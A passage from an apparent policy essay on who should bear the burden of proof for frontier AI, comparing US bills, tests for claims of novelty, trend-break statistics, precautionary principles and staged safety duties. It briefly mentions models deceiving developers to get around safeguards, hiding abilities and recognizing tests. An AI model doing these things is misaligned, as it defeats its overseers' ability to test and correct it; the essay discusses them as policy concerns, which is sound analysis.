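| Anthropic's draft | The government has to show an imminent risk of severe harm | The developer can release the model |
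| FRONTIER Act | Developers face outside evaluation, but no binding federal safety standards. The government needs grounds to block a model | The developer can probably release the model |
| MONITOR Act | The developer has to win approval before release | The developer has to wait |
| SAFE AI Act | The developer has to meet government safety standards. The Commerce Secretary can block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous | The developer has to wait if it can't show that it meets the standards. Otherwise the Secretary decides |

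The last column is partly a guess, because regulators would write many of the details and the SAFE AI Act is still a draft. An approval law can be lenient if the agency accepts weak evidence, and a law that lets the government block models can be strict if officials use that power often.

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, and Trahan has since revised it. The original, as described in *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, would have let the Commerce Secretary suspend models, including those a company used only internally, and would have stopped states from passing their own laws on several subjects. Its reportable incidents included loss of control and some cases in which a model deceived its developer to get around safeguards (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*), so regulators could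 have acted on warning signs before the model injured anyone. Trahan's revision drops the limits on stronger state laws, and Obernolte has not formally joined it.

Of the three, Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act is the most like drug approval. Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the current practice a de facto licensing system and notes that the administration has not published its framework. Outsiders therefore can't tell which models it covers. A secret standard is a poor way to assign a burden of proof because outsiders can't check whether a company has met it or whether officials apply it fairly.

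Celeste Maloy, the SAFE AI Act's only Republican sponsor, said that companies should be able to "show they've done their homework" before people widely use their systems, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before the companies used them internally. This is more like the supervision of nuclear plants than of medicines. Such supervision would cover accidents during development that a rule about public release would miss, if the evaluators arrived early enough.

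The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against outsiders and let the government limit how fast a company's models improve. Hashim and colleagues interpret the second provision as allowing the government to ban fully automated AI research. California lawmakers went further on December 7, when they introduced a package of bills that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026).

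The White House has relied on voluntary commitments from AI companies, which signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump in September. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, so the companies may choose their auditors before the standards are set.

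Under the accord, companies must give auditors something to examine, but a company that fails to satisfy its auditor breaks a promise, not a law. If the auditor reaches no clear conclusion, the company can decide what to do, subject to whatever the administration's unpublished framework requires. The accord's advantage is speed, since most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. Even if Congress had passed the act in early December, most of it would have taken effect in June 2028, three months after the date by which OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher.

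## When a claim of novelty is warranted

An official deciding whether to block a model will hear both that AI resembles earlier technologies and that it is unlike anything before it. The eight disputes so far suggest a way to judge such claims, because in each one side relied on a past pattern and the other said AI would break it.

### Eight disputes side by side

| Dispute | Past regularity | What produced it | What is said to be new | Demand for proof | Observed since |
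|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson and Yudkowsky | Growth sped up a few times, across whole economies | Many people sharing many small innovations | One AI that redesigns itself | Hanson asked Yudkowsky why one AI would overtake everyone | Several companies still compete, and world growth is ordinary |
| Counts of sudden jumps | Large jumps are rare | Progress is the sum of many small improvements | AI may cross a threshold | AI Impacts looked for a reason to treat AI as special | No jump worth ten years of progress |
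| Intelligence explosion | Fast growth levels off | Ideas get harder to find, and bottlenecks remain | AI does the research that improves AI | Thorstad asked advocates for extraordinary evidence | AI does part of the research, with unknown returns |
| Christiano and Yudkowsky | A slightly worse version comes first and matters almost as much | Worse versions are easier to build and still useful | AI is of little use until it is suddenly powerful | Christiano asked what would cause a jump | Progress was faster than forecast but fairly continuous |
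| AI as a normal technology | New technology takes decades to change an economy | Organizations and habits change slowly | AI improves itself and gets past the delays | Each side asked the other to justify an exception | Many people use AI, but growth is ordinary |
| Job losses | Automation did not end work | People got new tasks | AI can do the new tasks too | a16z asked pessimists for a much stronger case | Low unemployment, but less hiring of young people in exposed jobs |
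| Extinction | Humanity has survived | Deadly natural events are rare | Machines more intelligent than people | Yampolskiy asked developers to prove control. Narayanan and Kapoor asked for a basis for the risk estimates | Models broke into real systems, without a catastrophe |
| Regulation | Companies sold first and fixed problems later | Most harm was limited and reversible | Harm could be vast and permanent | Newsom asked for an empirical analysis. The Statement on Superintelligence asks for scientific consensus | New disclosure laws, and one break-in that went unnoticed for seven months |

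In most of these disputes, both sides accept that the pattern held in the past. People who fear mass unemployment accept that farm workers found other jobs, but they disagree with a16z about whether the process that created those jobs will continue. Counting more past inventions won't settle that disagreement.

The disputes differ in how many past cases there are to count. AI Impacts had 37 trends and Hanson had three speed-ups, while nobody can observe a past human extinction. The disputes also differ in whether the supposed new cause exists yet. AI already does some of the research that improves AI, but nobody has built a machine far more intelligent than people at everything.

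### Financial crises and the first nuclear weapons

The best-known collection of false claims of novelty is *This Time Is Different* (Reinhart and Rogoff, 2009), which covers eight centuries of financial crises. Reinhart explained that the title is ironic, because people keep saying it while believing that crises happen only to others.

An earlier article by the same economists, Reinhart and Rogoff (2008), uses data on 66 countries with about 90% of the world's output. Since 1800, governments had defaulted on foreign debts in five great waves, and at the peak of two of them nearly half of all countries were in default. Few governments defaulted between 2003 and 2007, but Reinhart and Rogoff warned, four years before Greece defaulted in 2012, that a new wave had followed every earlier lull.

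One reason for optimism at the time was that governments in poorer countries had begun to borrow at home instead of abroad. Many observers called this unprecedented and thought it made default on foreign debt much less likely. The usual datasets left out domestic debt, but Reinhart and Rogoff collected old records and found that it had averaged more than half of government debt for most of the period from 1900 to 2006.

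A history of financial crises is a biased sample of novelty claims. It includes people who said that this time was different and then lost their money, but leaves out many who said so and were right. One claim of novelty about a technology can also be true while another is false. In the late 1990s, American internet enthusiasts said that productivity had started to grow faster and that technology companies deserved their enormous share prices. They were right about productivity, but the Nasdaq index fell by more than three-quarters between March 2000 and October 2002.

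Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of a true claim of novelty. Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, attributes the jump in explosive power to the switch from chemical reactions to nuclear reactions, which release vastly more energy. By the figures Grace quotes, a kilogram of uranium holds about 17 million times as much energy as a kilogram of TNT. The first bombs used less than a thousandth of that advantage and still far surpassed every chemical explosive.

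A more powerful principle does not always cause a jump in performance. Grace notes that the first jet-powered cars to beat ordinary ones were not much faster, although jet cars later became much faster. She guesses that nuclear weapons were different because a chain reaction needs a critical mass, which ruled out weak early versions. A reader objected that engineers can build very small nuclear weapons, such as the American Davy Crockett, which could explode with the force of 10 tons of TNT. But its warhead weighed about 23 kilograms, so it was still over 400 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT.

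In March 1940, five years before the first atomic bomb was tested, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that a five-kilogram uranium bomb would explode with the force of several thousand tons of dynamite. They greatly underestimated how much uranium a bomb would need, but they were right that it would be thousands of times as powerful as existing bombs. Someone who relied on the thousand-year record of chemical explosives would have dismissed their claim.

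### A test for claims of novelty

Frisch and Peierls had much more than the observation that nobody had built such a bomb before. Their case suggests four conditions, which also help with the disputes about AI. A claim of novelty deserves weight if it:

1. names the past regularity that is supposed to end
2. identifies the mechanism that produced the regularity
3. gives evidence that AI removes or replaces that mechanism
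4. predicts something that the precedent does not.

The claim about domestic debt fails because governments had not borrowed mainly abroad in the past. A claim can also identify a real pattern but leave out its cause. For example, "AI is more powerful than any earlier technology, so it will end work" doesn't explain why earlier technologies failed to end work. Researchers would have something to investigate if the claim added that people kept getting new tasks, and that AI might do those too.

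The prediction is important because people can think of a plausible mechanism for almost anything. Enthusiasts in 1999 could point to a mechanism for the high share prices of internet companies, since the internet was changing how business was done. But their claim also implied that these companies would soon earn very large profits, and most did not.

A claim that fails the test may still be true. Yudkowsky pointed out that before life began, nobody could have described the mechanism that would lead to squirrels. The test measures how much support a claim has, and the probability we assign to an unsupported claim should stay close to its prior.

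### Faster research and a sudden leap

The claim that AI will speed up AI research passes much of the test. AI progress tends to keep a fairly steady pace for years at a time, partly because human researchers do the work and a company can't double their number every few months. OpenAI's agents already complete many short research tasks on their own, which is direct evidence that this dependence on human researchers is changing. Unlike the precedent, the claim also predicts that progress will speed up as AI takes over more of the work.

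The evidence that AI caused Anthropic's speed-up is mixed. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR thinks AI probably caused much of it but has no decisive evidence. nostalgebraist compares it with a similar speed-up at OpenAI in 2024, and argues that if better training methods caused that one and AI systems doing research then caused another, the best models should be improving about four times as fast as they originally did. They are not.

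AI may also have replaced less human work than test scores suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of the length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. The length estimated from benchmark scores is 33 times what OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times what Google found. This is strong evidence that a large part of the old mechanism remains, although it doesn't show how quickly that part is shrinking.

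Another difficulty is that research needs more than human labor. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that some new methods help more in larger training runs. In his hypothetical example, a method makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a large one 4 times as efficient. Some of the progress credited to better software would then depend on having more chips, which AI researchers can't supply through research alone. Davidson expects the effect to be small, because companies probably measure their progress over a few months, during which computing power grows little. He wants them to publish the data needed to check this.

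The claim that a single AI will leap from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful passes only part of the test. The regularity it would break is that slightly worse versions of a technology come first and have almost as large an effect. This happens because people look for useful versions, sell them and improve them. They are plainly doing so in AI, where companies earn tens of billions of dollars from imperfect models. The comparison between chimpanzees and humans gives little reason to expect this process to stop, because evolution had no such process.

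The sudden leap would also be hard to distinguish from gradual progress beforehand, since Yudkowsky expects economic growth to look ordinary until the leap. Evidence that models can hide their abilities would strengthen his claim. People can't sell or test an ability they don't know about, so AI could improve a great deal without anyone seeing the intermediate versions.

### Are the old causes still at work?

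People who argue from precedent should answer the same questions. They should say what pattern they rely on, what caused it, why those causes still operate, and what they expect to happen as a result.

Reinhart and Rogoff's warning about government debt does well on this test. They link past waves of default to changes in interest rates in the financial centers, swings in commodity prices and surges of foreign lending, none of which had gone away by 2008. Their argument does not assume that nothing ever changes, and their own data show that the median default has lasted three years since the Second World War, compared with six years before the war.

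Factory electrification is only a moderately good precedent, since an office that adopts AI has to reorganize its work, as factories did, but has little to rebuild. The argument from past automation holds for today's models, because new tasks still go to people, but not for machines that could do nearly every new task more cheaply than people can. taw's argument that people have always been wrong about a coming new world fails because it doesn't identify any common cause of the mistaken predictions.

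### What a clean record is worth

Even a perfect record leaves some chance of a surprise. Suppose that an outcome has occurred s times in n similar cases. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that it will occur in the next case as:

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

If an outcome has not occurred in any of ten cases, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance that it will occur in the next case at 1/12, or about 8%. The rule adds two imagined cases to the record, one in which the outcome occurred and one in which it did not, so that a short record does not imply certainty.

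The rule assumes that every underlying frequency was equally likely at the outset and that the next case comes from the same process as the earlier ones. Laplace applied it to the sunrise. He counted 5,000 years of history as 1,826,213 days and put the odds that the sun would rise the next day at 1,826,214 to 1. He added that someone who understood why the sun rises would be far more confident. Knowing the cause can also make someone less confident. In 1900, understanding what engines might soon do was more informative than a long record of steady demand for horses.

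To allow for a change in the process, a forecaster can mix two hypotheses. Suppose the outcome has a 2% chance if the old process continues and a 40% chance if a new one has replaced it. If c is the forecaster's credence, or degree of belief, that the new process is at work, the total chance is:

(1 − c) × 2% + c × 40%

A credence of 10% gives a forecast of 5.8% (1.8% + 4%), and a credence of 50% gives 21% (1% + 20%). Two people can therefore agree about what history shows and what the new process would do, yet give very different forecasts.

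More historical cases would do little to help them agree. If further cases reduced the chance under the old process from 2% to 1%, the second forecast would fall only from 21% to 20.5%. Evidence about whether the old process still applies matters much more, since every ten percentage points of credence change the forecast by 3.8 points.

Observing whether the outcome occurs would also change the credences, and an occurrence would change them more than a non-occurrence. If a period passes without the outcome, the person who started at 50% should drop to 38%, and the person who started at 10% should drop to about 6%. If the outcome occurs, they should rise to 95% and 69%. Periods without it therefore narrow their disagreement slowly, whereas a single occurrence would make both of them think the new process was probably at work.

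Many disputes about AI are largely about this credence. Narayanan and the AI Futures Project disagree about how likely a discontinuity is and how soon one might come. a16z and its critics disagree about whether AI will eventually do all of people's work or only part of it.

The dispute about extinction fits this description less well. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, both groups expected AI to surpass people this century and disagreed mainly about what would follow, which corresponds to the 40% in the formula.

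### Why a break in a trend shows up late

A change in a trend can be a sign that a new process is at work. Statisticians call a lasting change of this kind a structural break. van Norden (2010), in *Current Trends in the Analysis of Canadian Productivity Growth*, explains the usual way to find one, which builds on a test that the economist Gregory Chow published in 1960. The analyst fits one model to the whole series, then fits separate models before and after the suspected date, and compares the errors:

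W = T × (S − S₀ − S₁) / (S₀ + S₁)

T is the number of observations. S is the sum of the squared errors from the single model, and S₀ and S₁ are the sums from the two separate models. If there are 40 observations and splitting the series reduces the total squared error from 100 to 80, W is 10.

Whether a W of 10 is impressive depends on how the analyst chose the date. If the analyst picked it in advance, W for a model with two adjustable numbers exceeds about 6 only 5% of the time by chance. Trying many dates and keeping the best one makes a high W more likely by chance, so the 5% threshold rises to almost 12. Discussing AI, a commenter on *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* noted that a bent line can always fit the data at least as well as a straight one, so a better fit alone does not show that the trend has changed.

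Recent breaks are especially hard to confirm because few observations follow them. Analysts therefore usually don't look for breaks in the first and last 15% of a series. Hansen (2001), in *The New Econometrics of Structural Change*, searched much closer to the end of a series on American manufacturing and found a break in productivity. van Norden simulated 10,000 series with no break and found that this kind of search gave a false alarm 8.6% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Hansen's result remained statistically significant, but the probability of getting it by chance was about 1%, not 0.16%.

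A simple calculation shows why detection takes so long. In Canada, quarterly productivity growth, expressed as a yearly rate, typically strayed about 1.7 percentage points from its average. Averaging over n quarters reduces the noise to 1.7/√n. An analyst has about an even chance of detecting a change that is twice as large as the remaining noise, so:

quarters needed ≈ (2 × 1.7 / change in growth rate)²

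If growth doubles from 1.4% to 2.8% a year, this gives a wait of about 6 quarters. If growth rises by half, to 2.1%, the wait is 24 quarters, or 6 years, so halving the size of the change makes the wait about four times as long. Van Norden's more careful simulations gave about 6 quarters for the doubling and 5 years for the smaller rise.

American productivity began growing faster around 1995. According to a history of the period quoted by van Norden, analysts using standard tests still attributed the improvement to the business cycle as late as 1998. Professional forecasters barely changed their long-run estimates until 1999, then raised them sharply in 2000. The economist Robert Gordon, a prominent skeptic, accepted in 2003 that new data had refuted his earlier position, though he thought it had been defensible when he took it. The faster growth ended around 2005, so much of it had passed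 before the experts agreed it existed.

Agreement can also be premature, because statistical agencies revise their figures. In September 2006, one model estimated the chance that American productivity had been in a slow-growth period early that year at well under 10%. Its estimate rose to over 95% by December 2008, then fell to less than 60% fifteen months later.

AI researchers have the advantage that changes in AI can be much larger, but they often have only a few models to compare. METR's original report on the length of tasks AI can complete suggested, based on only six data points, that progress had sped up in 2024. *METR Time Horizons* describes a later update that confirmed the speedup. Task length had been doubling about every 3.5 months instead of every 7, or growing about 10-fold a year instead of 3.3-fold.

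Epoch AI dealt with the problem of flexible curves by fitting eight kinds of curve to early results and checking how well each predicted later ones. Three of its four measures showed a speed-up. The fourth, a programming test that allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, did not. It had only about a year of data from before companies began training models to reason at length, so the analysis could have missed a real speed-up. The other three measures mostly cover mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers automatically, so progress on other tasks may not have sped up as much.

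Cotra and Denain found a break in OpenAI's pretraining loss so large that it was visible within nine months. A break shows that something changed but doesn't identify the cause. One possible cause is that two years of ordinary research arrived at once. gw calls this "the null hypothesis to beat" and complains that METR left it out of its analysis. The complaint is fair, because this explanation doesn't require a new process. If OpenAI was working through a backlog, the loss should start falling more slowly once the backlog is gone, whereas if AIs doing research are responsible, it should keep falling quickly as they improve.

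## Combining precedent with precaution

Governments and companies have to make decisions before anyone knows why OpenAI's models are improving faster. They don't need to agree about the cause, because someone can believe that a disaster is unlikely and still take precautions against it. They can use precedent to help estimate how likely the disaster is, then decide whether that is likely enough to justify acting, given what is at stake.

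### How likely is likely enough?

Suppose a government is considering a measure that might prevent a disaster. The measure is worthwhile if the loss it can expect to prevent is larger than the cost:

p × e × L > C

Here p is the chance of disaster without the measure, e is the share of that risk the measure removes, L is the loss in a disaster, and C is the cost of the measure, including any benefits people give up. Dividing by e × L gives the lowest chance of disaster that justifies acting:

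p > C / (e × L)

If a disaster would cost 1,000 units, and a measure that costs 5 units would halve the risk, the measure is worthwhile when the probability of disaster is above 5/500, or 1%. An economist who is 97% sure that AI will turn out like electricity, but thinks there is a 3% chance of disaster, should therefore support the measure without changing her forecast.

At a threshold of 1%, the median AI expert from the 2022 tournament, who estimated 3%, would support this measure, but the median superforecaster, who estimated 0.38%, would not. If the same measure could be carried out for 1 unit instead of 5, the threshold would fall to 0.2% and both would support it. Making a precaution cheaper can therefore bring people to agree on it even when, as in the tournament, months of argument have not settled their disagreement about p.

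Precedent is also evidence about e and C. The history of drug approval, for example, gives some idea of how many useful products a strict rule keeps off the market.

High stakes alone don't justify precaution, because they can be high on both sides. If L and C are both ten times as large, the threshold is still 1%. Kaplow makes this point about criminal trials in *Burden of Proof*. A serious charge makes it worse to convict an innocent person, but also worse to free a guilty one. It may be true both that AI could kill everyone and that it could cure most diseases, and the threshold depends on the ratio between those stakes.

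### Standards of proof

Lawyers have used this kind of reasoning for decades. In 1968 the law professor John Kaplan proposed that a jury should convict if the probability of guilt, P, is high enough. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 13 Kaplan, “Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process”*, a set of lecture notes, gives his formula:

P > 1 / (1 + Dg/Di)

Dg is how bad it is to acquit a guilty person, and Di is how bad it is to convict an innocent one. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, the usual standard in civil cases. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad, the threshold is 91%.

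Kaplan's formula also gives the 1% threshold for the government's measure. Restricting AI when no disaster is coming wastes 5 units. Failing to restrict it when one is coming loses 495 units, the 500 the measure would have saved minus the 5 it would have used. The threshold is then 1 / (1 + 495/5), or 1%.

According to the lecture notes, a criminal court can decide to punish nobody, but a civil court has to make somebody bear the loss. If it awards no compensation, the victim pays for the accident. AI policy is more like a civil case in this respect, because a government that takes no action on a risky model makes the public bear the risk.

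Kaplow argues that a fixed standard of proof works badly for decisions about what people may do in the future. An examiner should want to be surer about someone who will drive a truck full of hazardous chemicals than about an ordinary driver. A doctor might recommend vitamins to patients who have only a small chance of benefiting, but would want to be almost certain before ordering a dangerous cancer treatment. For such decisions, Kaplow takes into account how common harmful cases are, how strongly the evidence points to harm, and what each decision would gain or lose. In terms of odds, the condition for restricting an activity is:

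prior odds × likelihood ratio > loss from restricting a harmless case / gain from restricting a harmful one

In the example, the right-hand side is 5/495, or 1 to 99. If precedent puts the odds of disaster at 1 to 499, new evidence with a likelihood ratio just above 5 is enough to justify the measure. This calculation combines precedent and precaution, because precedent supplies the prior odds and the stakes set the threshold that the updated odds must reach.

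### Whether scientists should consider the stakes

*Inductive Risk and Values* (Douglas, 2000) defines inductive risk as the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a scientific hypothesis. In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that this risk forces scientists to make moral judgments. *Philosophy of Science on the Moral Neutrality of Scientific Acceptance* (Audi, 1982) sets out his argument: scientists accept or reject hypotheses, no evidence makes a hypothesis certain, and how much evidence is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner's example was the hypothesis that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of some poison.

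Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should report probabilities and leave the decisions to others. Suppose tests make it equally probable that a batch of polio vaccine is free of live virus and that a batch of roller-skate bearings is free of defects. It might be sensible to ship the bearings and throw away the vaccine. If the vaccine were for pet monkeys instead of children, the decision could change even though the probability would be the same. The scientist can't know every use in advance, so there is no single correct point at which to accept the hypothesis.

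Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that it is the right one, so the same problem arises. Philosophers still disagree. Steele argues in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* that scientists who advise governments cannot avoid value judgments in practice, while Hatchwell defends Jeffrey in *Individual values and inductive risk*.

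AI companies already face this problem. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report* that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. No test can rule this out completely, so each company had to decide how small a chance was acceptable. Jeffrey's advice is still useful here, because if a company publishes its estimate of the risk separately from the level it considers acceptable, outsiders can accept the estimate and reject the level.

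### Versions of the precautionary principle

Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, calls the principle "notoriously difficult to define". The mildest well-known version is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under this version, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage. It does not specify how much evidence is enough to justify such measures.

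A group of scientists, lawyers and activists wrote a stronger version of the precautionary principle at the Wingspread conference center in Wisconsin in 1998. The Wingspread Statement calls for precautions when an activity threatens health or the environment, even if science has not fully established cause and effect. It also places the burden of proof on the activity's proponent, but sets no standard of proof.

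Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) apply the precautionary principle to AI in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*. They argue that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI, partly because states have a duty to protect life, though they acknowledge that lawyers still debate the principle's exact content. They also say that people generally agree the risk is "non-zero". That claim is too weak to guide policy, since almost nothing has a risk of exactly zero.

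The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to state when extreme caution is reasonable. *A core precautionary principle* (2006) adapts conditions from John Rawls for choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad:

1. Nobody has reliable probabilities.
2. The people deciding care little about gains beyond what the cautious option would secure.
3. The other options could end in an unacceptable way.
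4. The bad outcomes are realistic.

Superintelligence may meet the first and third conditions, and people dispute the fourth. The second is a bigger obstacle than it looks, because someone with a fatal illness may care a great deal about the cures that a more cautious policy would delay.

Jeffrey cites a proof by the statistician Abraham Wald that, under weak conditions, choosing by the worst outcome gives the same answer as assuming the least favorable probabilities. A government that says it is ignoring probabilities may therefore in effect be using very pessimistic ones. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) defends versions of this method that give the worst case extra weight without ignoring everything else. For example, if a government counted the loss from a disaster twice, its threshold would fall from 1% to 0.5%.

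Other philosophers doubt that a single rule can work. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) answers Gardiner with several precautionary practices from navigation, which it says together match people's intuitions better than his rule does. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, Steel allows different versions of the principle for different situations, each combining a harm condition, a knowledge condition and a recommended precaution. One version for AI might recommend delaying a model's release if the model could cause mass deaths and outside testers find evidence that it would help a novice do so. Steel also requires proportionality, which means that a version must not recommend against the precaution it recommends, and that people should choose the less costly precautions among those that pass this test.

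### Does the principle forbid everything?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in his 2005 book *Laws of Fear* that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid every option, including doing nothing. Strict rules on nuclear power, for example, can do harm if people burn more coal instead. Pausing AI could delay a cure or give the lead to a less careful developer, so someone could demand proof that the pause is safe.

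This objection is strongest against the Wingspread version. Its defenders can say that only new activities need proof, but then they have to explain why harm from a new technology counts for more than harm from going without it. The Rio version avoids the objection because it only rules out a bad argument for delay. Gardiner's version also avoids contradiction, but it doesn't settle what to do if both racing ahead and pausing could end in catastrophe. Steel's consistency requirement is meant to address this problem. If a knowledge condition is so lax that it condemns both AI and the pause, he would replace it with a stricter one.

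Another objection is that a tiny chance of a vast loss could justify almost anything. If the loss in the earlier example were a billion units instead of 1,000, the threshold would fall from 1% to 1 in 100 million. The Rio Declaration covers only "cost-effective" measures, but on these figures nearly every measure would be cost-effective. Wingspread sets no minimum probability. Gardiner's fourth condition and Steel's knowledge condition can both exclude far-fetched scenarios, but somebody has to decide which scenarios are far-fetched, and the test for claims of novelty is one reasonable way to do that.

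The threshold also offers some protection, because e is as hard to estimate as p when the numbers are tiny. Suppose a measure halves a one-in-a-million risk but has a one-in-a-million chance of causing the same disaster. It would raise the total risk to about 1.5 in a million. Nobody can estimate such small chances well enough to know whether the measure helps. The objection is also weaker for AI if Bengio was right to say, in his reply about Pascal's wager, that the probability is not tiny.

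### Whether to wait for evidence

The "evidence dilemma" that SB 53 was meant to reduce is also a central concern of the *International AI Safety Report*. Bengio and colleagues say it arises because AI's abilities grow quickly while evidence about its risks emerges slowly.

Waiting affects how well a measure works, as well as what people know about the risk. Suppose the measure in the earlier example would remove half the risk today but only a fifth of it in two years, because dangerous models would already be widely available. The threshold would then rise from 1% to 2.5%. A government that estimates the risk at 0.8% now, waits, and then learns that it is really 2% would find the measure no longer worthwhile, although at that risk it would have been worthwhile at the start.

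In 2024, Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers wrote that policies involving a large commitment should meet a high standard of evidence. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that setting the standard too high can prevent people from collecting the evidence. They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do, from process rules, which govern how they do it. Banning a food ingredient is a substantive rule, while requiring a nutrition label is a process rule. They accept that limited evidence can justify postponing a substantive rule, but consider it a reason to adopt process rules now. They list 15 goals for process rules, including registering advanced models, having outsiders assess them and protecting whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15 and the United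 States only one.

A test can be worthwhile even when the government has too little evidence to justify the measure itself. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the risk of disaster is 5% and a 90% chance that it is 0.25%. The average is about 0.7%, which is below the 1% threshold, so the measure is not yet worthwhile. But if the risk is 5%, the measure would save 25 units and cost 5, for a net gain of 20. A test that revealed the true risk would therefore be worth up to 2 units (10% of 20).

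Companies also have a reason not to collect such evidence. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns engineers about putting safety concerns in writing, because a plaintiff's lawyer could use the documents in court. Unless the law requires a record, the most useful evidence may never exist.

A clean record can also make people careless. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986, and Casper and colleagues say this success led people to neglect warnings. The burden of proof had shifted as well. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that made the booster rockets, later testified that engineers normally had to show that a launch was safe. The night before the accident, he and his colleagues had to show that it was unsafe, and they couldn't do so conclusively.

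Casper's group and Bommasani's disagree less than it first appears. In July 2025, the 17 researchers in Bommasani's group and three others recommended testing before release, more public disclosure, monitoring after release and legal protection for independent researchers, most of which is on Casper's list. The groups may still disagree about how much evidence should come before a ban and how burdensome process rules are. Casper and colleagues are probably right that registering a model is a small burden. Giving outsiders secure access to an unreleased model is a considerably larger one, so it needs a somewhat stronger justification.

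### If-then commitments and safety cases

Jeffrey observed that a bettor can adjust the stake to match his confidence, but a skater who tries thin ice can't arrange to fall in only part way. Governments can often act more like the bettor by staging the burden of proof, so that developers have to provide more evidence of safety as their models become more dangerous. Precedent suggests how high to set the burden at first, and new evidence raises or lowers it.

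If-then commitments are one way to combine precedent with precaution. A company or government decides beforehand that if a model shows a particular ability, certain safeguards must be in place before work continues. Someone who expects the ability next year and someone who expects it in 2050 can agree on the response now. Disaster agencies do something similar when they plan to evacuate a town if the river reaches a set height.

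A dangerous ability in an AI model is harder to measure than the height of a river. Bengio and colleagues warn that models have become better at recognizing tests. The trigger also has to come well enough before the danger to leave time to respond, and the safeguards have to exist by then. The company must also not be able to drop the commitment when it becomes expensive. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but most such promises are voluntary. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

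A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. British law has required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the early 1990s, following the 1988 explosion and fire on Piper Alpha that killed 167 people. Operators have to identify what could go wrong on their own platform and explain how they will prevent it, instead of just following a standard checklist.

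A developer could argue that its model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it from doing so, or that it would not try. The first argument is the easiest to test, but it fails once models become capable enough. The second requires experts to attack the safeguards and fail to get past them. The third requires evidence about a model's goals, which researchers do not yet know how to collect reliably. So even if the standard of proof stays the same, developers will find it harder to meet as their models improve.

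A safety case is useful only if its reviewers are willing to reject it. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the plane's safety case had missed the danger and was full of errors. The people who prepared it had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the analysis that was supposed to test that assumption as paperwork.

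### A staged burden in numbers

Suppose a government wants to prevent someone from using AI to make a biological weapon. It can choose among three duties for developers, each including the ones before it. The figures are invented, and the loss in a disaster is again 1,000 units.

| Duty | Total cost | Share of risk removed | Best choice when the risk exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish test results | 0.2 | 10% | 0.2% |
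| Add outside testing and safeguards | 2 | 40% | 0.6% |
| Win approval with a safety case | 14 | 80% | 3% |

The last column compares each duty with the one above it. Moving from outside testing to approval costs another 12 units and removes another 40% of the risk, so it is worthwhile when the risk exceeds 12/400, or 3%. Comparing approval only with having no rule would give a threshold of 14/800, or 1.75%. That threshold is too low, because outside testing has a larger net benefit than approval when the risk is between 1.75% and 3%.

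Search engines and earlier models have not led to such a disaster, so the government starts with an estimated risk of 0.5% and requires developers to publish test results. Then a study finds that novices using a new model complete difficult laboratory steps that other novices can't. If this result is four times as likely when a disaster is coming as when it isn't, the estimate rises to 2%, and developers have to add outside testing and safeguards. If police later catch someone using the model to plan an attack, and this evidence is twice as likely when a disaster is coming as when it isn't, the estimate rises to 3.9% and developers need approval.

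The burden of proof can also become lighter. Suppose that instead of the arrest, the new evidence is a larger, more realistic study that finds the model gives novices no advantage. If that result is five times as probable if no disaster is coming as if one is, the risk drops from 2% to 0.4%, and publishing test results is enough again. A year without an attack should hardly change the estimate, because even at a yearly risk of 2%, we would expect no attack in 98% of years.

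Evidence about the safeguards also matters. If users could easily get around them, so that the second duty removed only 10% of the risk, it would no longer be worth its cost. Approval would then become the best choice at about 2% instead of 3%.

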